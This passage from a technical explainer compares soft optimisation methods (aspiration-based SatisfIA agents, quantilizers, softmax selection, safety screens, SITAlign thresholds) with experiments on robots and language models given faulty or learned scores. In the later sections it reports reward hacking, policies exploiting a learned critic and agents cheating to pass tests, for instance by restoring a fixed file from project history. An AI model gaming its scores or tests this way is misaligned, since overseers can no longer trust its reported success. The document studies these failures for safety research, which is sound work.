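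A screen can also make the agent miss its target if the agent ignores the screen while planning. Suppose the agent arrives at the market by public transport with a target of 3.75, and the screen then rejects buying six apples. The agent buys three, and its average over all trips falls to 2. To avoid this, the agent has to exclude actions the screen would reject from its calculation of the feasibility intervals. Without buying six, a target of 2.5 is still feasible, but a target of 4 is not.

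The theorem covers only the metric. A quantilizer limits hidden harm of any kind relative to its base distribution, but the SatisfIA algorithm does not, so its safety depends on which two actions the agent picks.

### Meeting a target by going to extremes

The agent could meet a target in expectation much more simply by deciding at random at the start whether to maximise or minimise the metric for the whole task, with probabilities that give the right average. On the shopping trip, it would buy six apples with probability 5/12 and none with probability 7/12, which also averages 2.5.

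This would be disastrous in a task with higher stakes. SatisfIA's researchers imagine an agent that has to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, and the expected temperature would still equal the target.

The table compares this approach with the two ways of shopping described above. All three get 2.5 apples on average.

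| Plan | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home or walk | 17% | 83% | 0% | 1.1 |
| Public transport | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.1 |
| Minimise or maximise | 58% | 0% | 42% | 3.0 |

The SatisfIA algorithm makes extremes less likely but doesn't rule them out. If the current target lies outside an action's feasibility interval, the action-aspiration is one end of that interval, and an agent that takes the action will then maximise or minimise the metric for the rest of the task. This happens if the agent walks to the market when the target is 2.5, though this only means that it buys as few apples as it can. The designer can reduce the problem by calculating the intervals from two moderate plans instead of the most extreme ones.

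Another option is to give every action-aspiration the same relative position in its interval that the target has in the state's interval. This keeps aspirations away from the ends of their intervals but makes the results more variable. Suppose an agent can buy up to one apple a day for two days and has a target of one. It buys exactly one under the original rule, but under the alternative it buys an apple with probability one half each day, so half the time it ends up with none or two.

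### Choosing the two actions

Many plans can meet the same target, and the agent can use this freedom to choose a safer one. A rule for choosing among ten actions has nine probabilities to set, since all ten must sum to one. Argmax fixes all nine if a single action has the highest score. Meeting a target in expectation imposes only one equation, which leaves eight free.

SatisfIA's researchers suggest drawing both actions by softmin on a safety loss, which makes actions with a lower loss more likely. The agent draws the under-achieving action from all those that qualify, and draws the over-achieving one separately. It can add several losses together or apply them as successive filters, and it can set β from the range of the losses.

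For the shopping trip, suppose the losses are 0 for staying at home, 0.1 for walking and 0.3 for public transport, and β is 5. The over-achieving action is walking with probability 73% and public transport with probability 27%. The under-achieving action is staying at home with probability 82% and public transport with probability 18%. If either draw gives public transport, the agent always takes it, because its aspiration equals the target. The agent therefore walks 50% of the time, takes public transport 40% and stays at home 10%. It often takes public transport, despite the higher loss, because that option fits the target. A larger β would make this less common.

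*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes two possible losses in detail. *Disordering potential* measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. If the agent could bring about any one of k different endings with certainty, its disordering potential is log₂ k bits. The same formula gives a person's power over k goals, but here it applies to the agent, and a lower value is safer.

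The second loss is the KL divergence from a default policy, which the agent could learn by watching humans do similar tasks. It favors actions that people would take, as a base distribution does, but sets no fixed limit on how far the agent can depart from them.

Dima and colleagues argue that the random draw is itself a safety measure, because an action chosen at random from the adequate ones is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Like any even draw, it fails if most of the adequate actions share the same fault.

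### Why simple safety losses failed

In the project's fourteen-apples problem, the agent can harvest or eat up to six apples a day for a week. It could avoid extremes by harvesting two every day, but both of the simple losses described earlier made it harvest the maximum on two days instead.

The first loss was supposed to keep the agent away from maximising and minimising. It is lowest when an action's aspiration is near the middle of its feasibility interval. If the agent harvests a apples on the first day, six days remain, so its total can be anywhere from a − 36 to a + 36. The middle of that interval is a, which is closest to the target of 14 when a = 6, the largest harvest allowed. The next day the target is 8, so six is again the closest.

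The second loss is lowest when the day's harvest is near zero, the middle of the possible range of −6 to 6. The agent therefore harvests nothing for as long as it can. It has to start on the fifth day, because the two days after that can bring in at most 12 apples.

The researchers also tried adding the two losses. If the agent harvests *a* apples when it still needs *e*, the sum of the squared distances is (*e* − *a*)² + *a*², which is smallest when the agent harvests half of what it still needs. On the first day half would be seven, but the agent can harvest at most six, so it harvests six, then four, two and one on the following days.

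All of these losses cover only one step ahead. A third loss has the same problem. It is meant to make results less variable by favouring actions whose aspirations are close to the target. On the shopping trip, it favours public transport, whose aspiration is exactly 2.5, even though staying at home or walking gives a much less variable result. Disordering potential covers later steps too, because the agent calculates it backwards from the end of the task.

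### Aiming for a range

Hitting an exact average may require very precise behaviour, so the designer can set an *aspiration interval* instead. For example, the household could ask for its usual number of apples, give or take two. Each action then gets its own interval, which is the closest one to the target interval that is no wider and fits in the action's feasibility interval. The agent uses the midpoints of these intervals to calculate its probabilities.

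Suppose the target on the shopping trip is 2 to 3 apples, with a midpoint of 2.5. Walking gets the interval 3 to 4, with a midpoint of 3.5, and staying at home gets 0. The agent therefore walks with probability 2.5/3.5 = 5/7. Depending on what it does at the market, it will average between 2.1 and 2.9 apples, which is within the target. The guarantee is the same as before, except that the expected total falls within the target interval instead of matching an exact value.

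Satisficing is the special case in which the top of the interval is the highest total the agent could achieve. The agent then aims for at least a certain amount, and maximising would also meet that goal. The entry *soft optimizer* on the website Arbital adds that building another agent that maximises may be acceptable to a satisficer. Dima and colleagues point out that their agent may stop being a satisficer partway through a task, because its intervals tend to shrink from step to step. Once the top of the interval is below the highest achievable total, the agent can no longer maximise.

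A metric can also represent an event. If it is 1 when the task ends in an acceptable state and 0 otherwise, its expected total is the probability of that outcome. An interval from 0.9 to 1 then means aiming for at least a 90% chance of success.

### Several metrics at once

Many tasks involve more than one quantity. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. Their agent has an *aspiration set*, which contains every acceptable combination of expected totals. The agent does not need the exchange rate between fruit and money that a maximiser would need. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

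With two metrics, such as the expected number of apples and the expected cost, each plan corresponds to a point on a graph. The points the agent can reach form a polygon, which may have many corners. To keep the calculation manageable, the agent finds three *reference plans* whose points form a triangle that overlaps the aspiration set, and works inside that triangle.

At each step, the agent first picks one action freely from the whole list, perhaps by softmin on a safety loss. For each corner of the triangle, it then picks another action that could move the expected result towards that corner. It sets the probabilities of these four actions so that the average result is acceptable and the freely chosen action is as likely as possible. With d metrics, there are d + 1 reference plans and d + 2 actions to mix. With one metric, the agent mixes the freely chosen action with a single action that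 moves the average in the opposite direction.

The computation at each step grows in proportion to the number of actions and as a power of the number of metrics. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find the reference plans. In tests on small random environments, the number of plans the agent had to try seemed to grow in proportion to the number of metrics. As with one metric, the guarantee requires an accurate world model.

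The designer can use this method to limit the probability of harmful events. For example, a robot might have to deliver a cup with a probability of at least 90% and break something with a probability of at most 1%. This limit covers the whole task, whereas a screen checks one action at a time and could pass a long series of actions that each carry a small risk. However, the guarantee still allows the agent to take the full 1% risk. If the model underestimates the risk of breakage, the real probability may be higher than 1%.

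### Thresholds for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds to the output of language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one quality, such as helpfulness, and satisfices only on secondary ones, such as harmlessness, by keeping them above a minimum on average.

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, SITAlign takes ten likely tokens from a base model and estimates the final reward for each quality if the text continues with that token. With one secondary quality, it then draws token z with probability proportional to

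p₀(z) × exp(β × (Q₁(z) + λ × Q₂(z))),

where p₀(z) is the base model's probability, Q₁ and Q₂ are the estimated rewards for the main and secondary quality, and λ is a weight that is never negative. This is softmax choice with a base distribution. The weight λ is zero if the text would meet the threshold anyway, and larger if the threshold is hard to meet. Finding the exact weight would take too long at every token, so SITAlign uses an approximation.

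The case for a threshold rests on a test of harmlessness scores. The researchers generated 20 responses to each prompt with a small chat model, scored them with a reward model and asked GPT-4 whether they were harmless. The scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged about 90% of the responses scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so the researchers saw little need to push scores higher, although GPT-4 judged the other 10% or so to be harmful.

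The main experiments compared SITAlign with MOD, a method that maximises a weighted sum of rewards. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with a baseline model's, and the researchers counted how often the method won or tied. They set SITAlign's threshold with the aim that it would win or tie half the time on the secondary quality. On prompts that tested helpfulness and harmlessness, SITAlign's rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's. It also beat MOD on the main quality in two other tests, one pairing helpfulness with humour and the other pairing summary quality with faithfulness.

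MOD did better on the secondary qualities, so the result is more a different balance between two goals than a clear improvement. Which balance is better depends on whether the threshold is high enough. When the researchers raised the threshold, the secondary quality improved at first and then levelled off, while the main quality got worse.

None of these experiments tested whether thresholds protect against wrong scores. There is some reason to think they would for the secondary qualities, since SITAlign stops favouring higher harmlessness scores once the text is sure to meet the threshold. For helpfulness it has no such stopping point, and only the base model limits how far it pursues higher scores. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves to future research the effect of thresholds on reward over-optimisation, in which a model gets higher scores by exploiting errors in them.

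## Experiments with faulty scores

Khattar and colleagues ran the most direct test of how softer choice performs when scores are wrong, using a simulated robot. They deliberately put errors into the physics simulator that scores the robot's candidate actions. They also kept an accurate copy of the simulator so they could compare each chosen action's score with its correct score.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

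The study used 60 cases from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark, made up of 20 household tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, at three levels of difficulty. Khattar and colleagues ran every case ten times per setting. At each decision, the robot took the candidate with the highest combined score, in which safety and task progress counted equally.

The simulator had one of three errors. *Position noise* shifted the predicted positions of objects at random, typically by 10 centimetres in each direction. An *under-responsive arm* moved less in the simulator than it really would, and an *over-responsive arm* moved more. The errors affected only the scores. A run counts as a safe completion if the robot finishes the task and breaks no safety constraint.

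| Scores from | Candidates | Safe completions | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate simulator | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Under-responsive arm | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Over-responsive arm | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| The three errors pooled | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Accurate scores cut violations by more than half. Faulty scores helped much less, and position noise removed nearly all of the benefit. Even so, choosing among 75 candidates with a faulty simulator was slightly better on average than taking the first action the policy proposed.

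Performance on some groups of tasks did get worse as the number of candidates increased. On the hardest tasks involving people, with an over-responsive arm, safe completions fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. A larger set of runs showed a similar fall, from 77% to 64%. The winner's curse appeared in a frying pan placement task with position noise, where the average faulty score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 with 5 candidates to 0.196 with 75, while their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. But Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and other groups showed no steady decline. In the tasks involving people, the faulty scores of the chosen actions fell too, so inflated scores may not explain the drop there.

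### What a screen would have changed

Safety-first selection would have removed every candidate with a predicted violation. To see what difference that makes, Khattar and colleagues replayed saved decisions from runs with position noise. They had per-candidate records for the 40 cases at the two easier levels. At each decision, they applied safety-first selection to the first 5 candidates, then to more, up to all 75.

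This procedure picked an unsafe action at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. All were missed unsafe actions. They make up only a little over 1% of decisions, but about two occur for every five runs.

Part of the increase may have a less worrying cause. The count for 5 candidates leaves out the 268 decisions at which no candidate passed the screen. With 75 candidates, at least one always passed, so that count includes those decisions, which were probably made in dangerous situations. The replay also can't show where a robot that always used the screen would have ended up, because its earlier choices would have been different.

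The two arm errors gave the same trend. As the number of candidates grew, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 with an under-responsive arm and from 16 to 42 with an over-responsive one. These runs used the combined score, but a screen would not have prevented any of these choices. If the action with the highest combined score has no predicted violation, it also has the most predicted progress of all the actions that pass the screen, so the screened robot would pick the same action.

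If the simulator predicts the same clear path for two candidates, but one would actually hit a hand, any rule that uses only those predictions must treat them alike. A designer could require a wider margin, for instance by rejecting any path predicted to come within 20 centimetres of a hand. That would catch some missed unsafe actions but also reject many safe ones, and the designer would need to know roughly how large the errors are to choose the margin. To tell the two candidates apart, the robot needs other evidence, such as a second camera or a better simulator. Choosing at random can make the robot take the bad one less often, though it can't identify which one is bad.

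### Softmax in place of argmax

In earlier work on robots, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (*Steering Your Generalists*, 2024) sampled actions from general-purpose policies, scored them with a learned value function and drew one by softmax. They describe the temperature as balancing trust in the policy against trust in the scores. Their method improved performance on real robots by 82% over the policies alone, not over argmax.

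Khattar and colleagues compared softmax with argmax directly, always with 75 candidates. They took the idea from work on language models, including that of Khalaf and colleagues. They tried four values of β and highlight one for each error:

| Error | β | Safe completions, argmax → softmax | Violations, argmax → softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
| Under-responsive arm | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
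| Over-responsive arm | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

At β = 0.5, the softest setting, the robot lost most of the gain over the unaided policy. No single β was best for both safety and completion under every error. Khattar and colleagues call the benefit modest.

Chance may explain some of the improvement. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so the rise in completion from 48.7% to 53.0% is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the fall in violations from 7.8% to 5.2% is about 1.8. The two higher completion rates also exceed the 49.8% that argmax reached with accurate scores. Either chance contributed, or softmax also compensated for a weakness in the accurate score, which covers only the next five control steps.

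The robot's choices were less random than the values of β suggest, because the study divides each score by the typical spread of scores among candidates at one decision. At β = 16, a lead of one such spread multiplies an action's odds by e¹⁶, or about nine million. The robot therefore chose almost exactly as it would under argmax whenever one candidate was clearly ahead, and chose at random only among near-ties. If the gains are real, they came from hedging between actions that scored almost the same.

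Khattar and colleagues tested softmax only on the combined scores, not after the safety-first screen, so their results don't show how well the two would work together. On combined scores, softmax sometimes draws an action that the simulator predicts to be unsafe. Under the paper's formula, a violation in one of the five predicted steps lowers the combined score by 0.1. At β = 0.5 with an under-responsive arm, softmax is still about an eighth as likely to draw such an action as an equally promising one with no predicted violation. A screen would remove the unsafe action before the draw, so a screened robot might work with a smaller β than these results suggest.

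### Changing the weights

If the safety and progress scores are not equally reliable, a different weighting might help. Khattar and colleagues fitted new weights for each error, using saved decisions whose accurate scores they knew. On the hardest tasks involving people, with an over-responsive arm and β = 16, the new weights raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 runs and cut violations from 6 to 2.

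The results over the wider set of cases were mixed. All figures are for β = 16:

| Error | Safe completions, original → fitted weights | Violations, original → fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Under-responsive arm | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Over-responsive arm | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

Under position noise, the fit gave the safety score a weight of zero. Ignoring every predicted violation led to only four more runs with a violation out of 600, so the safety predictions must have been nearly useless at that noise level. For the arm errors, the weights came from just three cases, which the evaluation left out. The new weights also changed how sharply the robot chose. With an under-responsive arm, the fitted rule was three to four times less sharp than the original, which may partly explain its poor result.

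### Scores learned from people

Many robots get their scores from a network trained on human judgements, and nobody chose the network's errors. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained such networks on pairs of clips of simulated robots, where a person or a program had labelled the better clip in each pair. Their planner starts from a policy that copies recorded behaviour. At each step it makes 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan, scores them and gives each a softmax weight. It then carries out the first action of the plans' weighted average, instead of drawing one plan at random.

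The table shows the true reward per run. The last column uses the true reward as the score.

| Task and source of labels | Copied policy alone | Learned score, β = 1/3 | Learned score, β = 100 | True score, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping robot, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
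| Opening a drawer, person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

A large β did worse than a small one in every row with learned scores. The worst case was the drawer task with human labels, where the planner failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs at β = 10 and above, although the copied policy opened it every time. But sharper choice helped on another task, opening a window, with every number of labels the researchers tried.

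The usual accuracy check did not reveal the failure with the drawer. The network trained on human labels predicted unseen judgements with 97% accuracy, the best in the study. But people can easily tell a clip in which the robot opens the drawer from one in which it doesn't, while the planner has to rank 256 nearly identical plans. Bakshi and Bose traced the problem to 55 of the 300 pairs that the labeller could not tell apart. Another network judged 88% of unseen pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true results. Bolla found a similar gap when testing models that predict danger.

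Bakshi and Bose also compared several remedies:

- The ramp rule, based on chi-squared divergence, gave about the same true reward as softmax when both departed equally far from the base distribution. It helped mainly by departing less.
- Pessimistic scoring, which subtracts the disagreement among five networks from their average, raised the drawer result with the program's labels from 504 to 801. It did little for the drawer with human labels and didn't help with the plate, probably because the five networks shared the same mistakes.
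- Spending half of the 500 drawer labels on the planner's own behaviour raised the result from 504 to 834.
- Setting the sharpness from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own candidates was the safest remedy. The planner succeeded in every run with the drawer and the plate, though it never beat the copied policy on those tasks. Most of these tests used the true reward to rank the pairs, which a real robot couldn't do.

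Drawing one plan at random from the softmax weights did worse than averaging on the running robot and the drawer, because averaging cancels some of the noise in the individual plans. *Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) also tested averaging. On simulated tasks, a robot that carried out a softmax-weighted average of eight candidate actions succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 54.1% when it took a single candidate. These results are little evidence about random choice, because averaging is a different operation. Averaging can also make safe actions dangerous. If one safe path passes to the left of a glass and another to the right, their average may go through the glass, so a screened agent would have to test the average as well. Averaging is also impossible for an agent that chooses between computer commands.

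### When a small β only slows the damage

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied an error that softer choice doesn't fix. They trained robot policies to get high scores from a network that rates camera images of the robot as it tries to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before this training to 24.2% after it. Policies trained on the simulator's own record of success instead had such failures in only 10.0% of trials.

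Both rates rose because the network scored both outcomes well above average. Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because in most failures no drawer moved much. Under softmax with a base distribution and a small β, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, so wrong-drawer failures become more common at any small β above zero. In the experiments, too, gentler training only slowed their growth.

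Luo and colleagues trained the policy instead of choosing among its candidates, but the same formula applies to a softmax draw from a large sample. They corrected the score by putting the other drawers back in place after each simulated attempt, rendering the final images again and scoring the new images. This removed the credit for moving the wrong drawer, and wrong-drawer failures on the physical robot fell to 10.8%.

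### Language-model agents

Choosing among more candidates does not always lead an agent to exploit its scores. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that work at a computer and use a second model to select each action from several candidates. Another model checked 2,300 attempts that had passed their tests and found cheating in 17, such as restoring the fixed version of a file from the project's history instead of fixing the file. No setting had more than three cases, and none had a rate of cheating significantly different from that of the same agent without selection. This may be because the tasks offered few shortcuts that looked like progress.

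*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses small grid worlds where the visible reward deliberately differs from a hidden measure of safety. Optimising the visible reward reliably increased it, but did not improve the safety measure and sometimes lowered it.

### Tests of quantilizers

Experiments with quantilizers are older and smaller. Everitt and colleagues used a grid of 25 tiles. One faulty tile shows a reward of 1, but its true reward is 0. One, two or four goal tiles are worth 0.9, and empty tiles are worth 0.1. They compared three agents on this grid. An ordinary learning agent mostly takes the move that looks best, a second agent draws each move by softmax, and the quantilizer settles on a random tile whose observed reward is above a threshold. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps.

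| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Random tile, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Random tile, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Random tile, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The third agent did far better on average, but any one run could go badly because the agent might settle permanently on the faulty tile. An exactly even draw would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 in the three columns at every threshold. The results with two and four goal tiles are close to these averages, but the results with one goal tile are lower, and much lower at the higher thresholds.

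The comparison also puts softmax at a disadvantage, because the softmax agent randomises at each move while the third agent randomises once over destinations. The faulty tile therefore keeps drawing the softmax agent back. If softmax instead chose once between destinations worth 0.9 and 1, it would pick each almost equally often at β = 2.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in 2019. In each, the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted:

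- In Mountain Car, the designer wanted the car to reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right.
- In Hopper, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to travel forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the ordinary game score, but the designer didn't want the agent to collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

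The base distribution for each game came from recordings of people playing it. The number of recorded games ranged from 380 for pinball to 3,835 for Hopper. Each quantilizer was a network trained to imitate the top-scoring fraction q of the recordings. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the score.

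The maximising agents got high scores by doing the wrong thing. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers did better in all three games. But plain imitation avoided the same failures, and only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper clearly beat it. Larger values of q made little difference there, and in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

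Carey's theorems suggest a different pattern. Pinball was the only game in which a quantilizer had a guarantee, because trapping the ball could only lower the true value. The success in Hopper probably reflects a better score, since people who leaned further forward also tended to travel further. The amount of data may also matter. The top 1% of the recordings is about 38 games of Hopper but only about 4 of pinball, which is very little to learn from.

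Direct tests of quantilizers since then are hard to find. Carey's agents also learned to imitate whole games, so the results don't show how well a robot would do if it screened a list of candidate actions and drew one from the top fraction.

### Tests of aspiration-based agents

*SatisfIA*'s exact guarantee assumes that the agent already has an accurate model of the world. *Aspiration based Q learning*, a report on an internship that Heitzig supervised, describes agents that learn their estimates by trial and error. These agents did well on simple choices between options with random rewards, but often missed their targets in a boat-racing game and a small grid world.

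The cause was the accuracy of their estimates. A maximiser can choose well even if all its estimates are half the true values, as long as they are in the right order. With the same estimates, an agent that aims for 10 apples will overshoot, because an action it believes is worth 10 is actually worth 20. The best results came from a simpler method that subtracts each reward from the remaining target, because the agent can then correct some of its earlier mistakes. This method is not guaranteed to meet the target on average, since one unexpectedly large reward can leave a target that the agent cannot reach.

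These agents missed their targets because they had not yet learned accurate values. None of the experiments used a score that left out something important, which is the problem aspiration levels are meant to make less dangerous.

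## What each rule costs and how to set its parameter

In the experiments, the same rule could help or harm depending on its setting. The table shows how much value different settings lose in the ten-action example, where the action scored 10 is really worth −10.

| Rule | Chance of taking the bad action | Expected true value | Expected value if all scores are right | Does better than argmax if the chance of the error is above |
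|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 100% | −10 | 10 | – |
| Even draw | 10% | 3.5 | 5.5 | 25% |
| Softmax, β = 0.1 | 15% | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 63% | −3.2 | 9.4 | 8% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.6 | 17% | 4.2 | 7.5 | 15% |
| Even draw from scores of 5 or more | 17% | 4.2 | 7.5 | 15% |
| Target of 6, met by the action scored 6 | 0% | 6 | 6 | 20% |

A designer doesn't know whether the top score is wrong, so the last column gives the chance of error, π, above which each rule does better than argmax. Argmax has an average true value of 10 − 20π. A rule that has an average score of U and takes the action scored 10 with probability p has an average true value of U − 20πp, so it does better than argmax if π is above (10 − U) / (20 × (1 − p)).

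Softmax with β = 1 does badly if the error is certain, but it loses only 0.6 points if the scores are right. It is therefore worth using once the chance of the error exceeds 8%, compared with 25% for an even draw.

The quantilizer and the threshold of 5 give the same results because they draw from the same six actions. No other value of q does better here if the error is certain.

Setting the target at 6 gives up 4 points only if a higher score is always better. If a household needs six apples, an agent that brings six loses nothing by not bringing ten.

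### An error in the middle of the ranking

The agent with a target of 6 avoids the bad action only because the error is in another action's score. If the action scored 10 were fine and the action scored 6 were really worth −10, the agent would choose the bad action.

| Rule | Chance of taking the bad action | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 0% | 10 |
| Even draw | 10% | 3.9 |
| Softmax, β = 0.1 | 10% | 4.7 |
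| Softmax, β = 1 | 1% | 9.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.6, or threshold of 5 | 17% | 4.8 |
| Target of 6, met by the action scored 6 | 100% | −10 |
| Target of 6, met by an even draw from scores 2 to 10 | 11% | 4.2 |

Argmax is now the safest rule. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) make the same point in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* about language models whose answers pass through a learned safety filter before a reward model ranks them. Softer choice limits how far the ranking can favour unsafe answers that the filter missed, but whether it is safer than taking the top-ranked answer depends on the reward model. If the reward model puts safe answers at the top, softer choice only adds risk.

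The last two rows have the same target but very different results, because a target fixes the average score but not how the agent reaches it. An agent that relies on one action gets −10 if the error is at 6 and 6 if it is at 10. An agent that spreads its choice over nine actions gets 4.2 and 3.8 in the same two cases.

### Why no positive β beats an even draw here

With the error back on the action scored 10, softmax does worse than an even draw at every β above zero. Khalaf and colleagues show that, in general, a small increase in β raises the expected true value only if the score and the true value have a positive covariance under the agent's current probabilities. This means that among the actions the agent is likely to draw, those with higher scores must tend to be better.

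Raising β from 0 shifts probability from the actions scored 1 to 5 to those scored 6 to 10. Per unit of β, the shift among the nine accurate actions initially adds 3.75 to the expected true value, while the extra probability on the bad action subtracts 4.5. The net effect, −0.75, is the covariance. It stays negative at every larger β because the bad action gains probability faster than any other. The best setting is slightly below zero, at about β = −0.03, where the agent mildly prefers low scores, but this raises the expected true value only from 3.50 to 3.51.

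The result is a close one. If the bad action were worth −8 instead of −10, a very small positive β would help slightly.

A quantilizer does better than softmax because it drops the lowest-scoring actions without favouring the highest-scoring ones. At q = 0.6 it takes the bad action 17% of the time and has an average score of 7.5. Softmax with the same 17% chance averages only 6.5.

A designer who was certain of the error would remove the action. If the chance of the error is 25%, argmax and the even draw both average 5, and intermediate settings do better. Softmax does best at β ≈ 0.55, averaging 6.6, and the quantilizer does best at q = 0.3, averaging 7.3.

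### When the screen removes more actions

Suppose a stricter screen also removes the harmless actions scored 1 to 4 but leaves the bad action in. An even draw from scores of 5 or more still takes the bad action 17% of the time. The quantilizer now draws from the top 60% of six actions, or 3.6 actions, so it takes the bad one 28% of the time, and its expected true value falls from 4.2 to 3.1. Softmax with β = 0.1 takes the bad action 21% of the time, up from 15%.

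The correction is to draw from the top q/s of the survivors, where s is the share of the base distribution that passes. Here q/s is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the draw is even over all six survivors.

A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness. If the screen removes the actions scored 7, 8 and 9 instead, only three survivors score 5 or more, and the agent takes the bad action 33% of the time. The quantilizer draws from 4.2 actions and takes the bad one 24% of the time. A designer could calculate the size of both groups and have the agent draw from the larger one, which avoids the worse result in each case.

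### Setting a rule from the screen's error rate

A designer can set most of these rules using κ, the share of surviving actions that are unsafe, weighted by base probability. If a rule makes no action more than R times as likely as it is under the base distribution restricted to survivors, the chance of choosing an unsafe action is at most Rκ, wherever the unsafe actions rank. A designer who accepts a risk of ρ per choice can therefore set R as high as ρ/κ.

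In the earlier example, one survivor in 91 was unsafe. For a risk of 5%, R is 0.05 × 91 ≈ 4.5. The table gives the sharpest setting of each rule that is guaranteed to stay within this limit. In the table, w is the range of the scores, and the last column assumes that the survivors' scores are evenly spread.

| Rule | Limit R | Sharpest setting | Average percentile of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
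| Quantilizer | 1/q | q = 0.22 | 89 |
| Best of N survivors | N | N = 4 | 80 |
| Ramp | 1 + βw | βw = 3.5 | 75 |
| Softmax | exp(βw) | βw = 1.5 | 62 |

The limits for the ramp and softmax must hold for any distribution of scores. Both rules stay well within these limits when scores are evenly spread, so a designer who knew the distribution could set either rule to choose more sharply.

Wachi and colleagues give a bound for any rule with a limited chi-squared divergence from the survivors' base distribution. The chance of taking an unsafe action differs from κ by at most

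√(χ² × κ × (1 − κ)).

For the ramp, χ² is at most βw. Clipping the scores at a minimum and a maximum keeps w finite. The χ² bound on risk covers more rules than the table does, but it is looser when unsafe survivors are rare. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 5% in this example would require βw = 0.14, at which the ramp would nearly copy the base distribution.

No setting of the ramp or the quantilizer can guarantee a risk below κ. That requires a better screen or a better source of candidates.

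The designer still needs an estimate of κ. Suppose the screen estimates the probability that each action is safe, and passes those at b or above. An unsafe action that passes has a true safety of 0 and an estimate of at least b, so the squared error on it is at least b². If the screen's average squared error over the base distribution is ε² and a share s passes, then, as Wachi and colleagues show,

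κ ≤ ε² / (b² × s).

With a typical error ε of 0.1, a threshold b of 0.9 and half the actions passing, κ is at most 2.5%. A quantilizer then needs q ≥ 0.49 to keep the risk at or below 5%. To measure ε, someone must independently check the safety of a sample of actions.

### Setting β

Because the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, a designer can divide by their range, as SatisfIA's agents can do with their safety losses:

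β = η / (highest score − lowest score).

The most likely action is then exp(η) times as likely as the least likely one, whatever units the scores use. For the ten actions, η = 3 gives β = 1/3. The agent takes the action scored 10 in 29% of choices, 20 times as often as the action scored 1.

The same formula limits any single action's probability. To keep it below c with N candidates, η can be at most

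ln(c × (N − 1) / (1 − c)).

For a limit of 20%, η can be 0.8 with 10 candidates and 3.2 with 100. A fixed η therefore makes the choice softer as the agent considers more candidates.

One outlier can distort the scaling. Suppose an error raises the top score from 10 to 100. The range grows to 99, and β falls to 0.03. The agent then chooses the outlier 66% of the time and barely distinguishes among the other actions. The action scored 9 is only 1.3 times as likely as the action scored 1. This is still better than keeping β at 1/3, which would make the agent practically certain to choose the outlier.

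An outlier at the bottom instead makes the choice more random. If the lowest score is −90 rather than 1, the range is 100. The chance of choosing the action scored 10 then drops from 29% to 12%, close to an even draw, even though the good actions have not changed. A designer should therefore calculate the range after screening, which removes at least some of the worst candidates.

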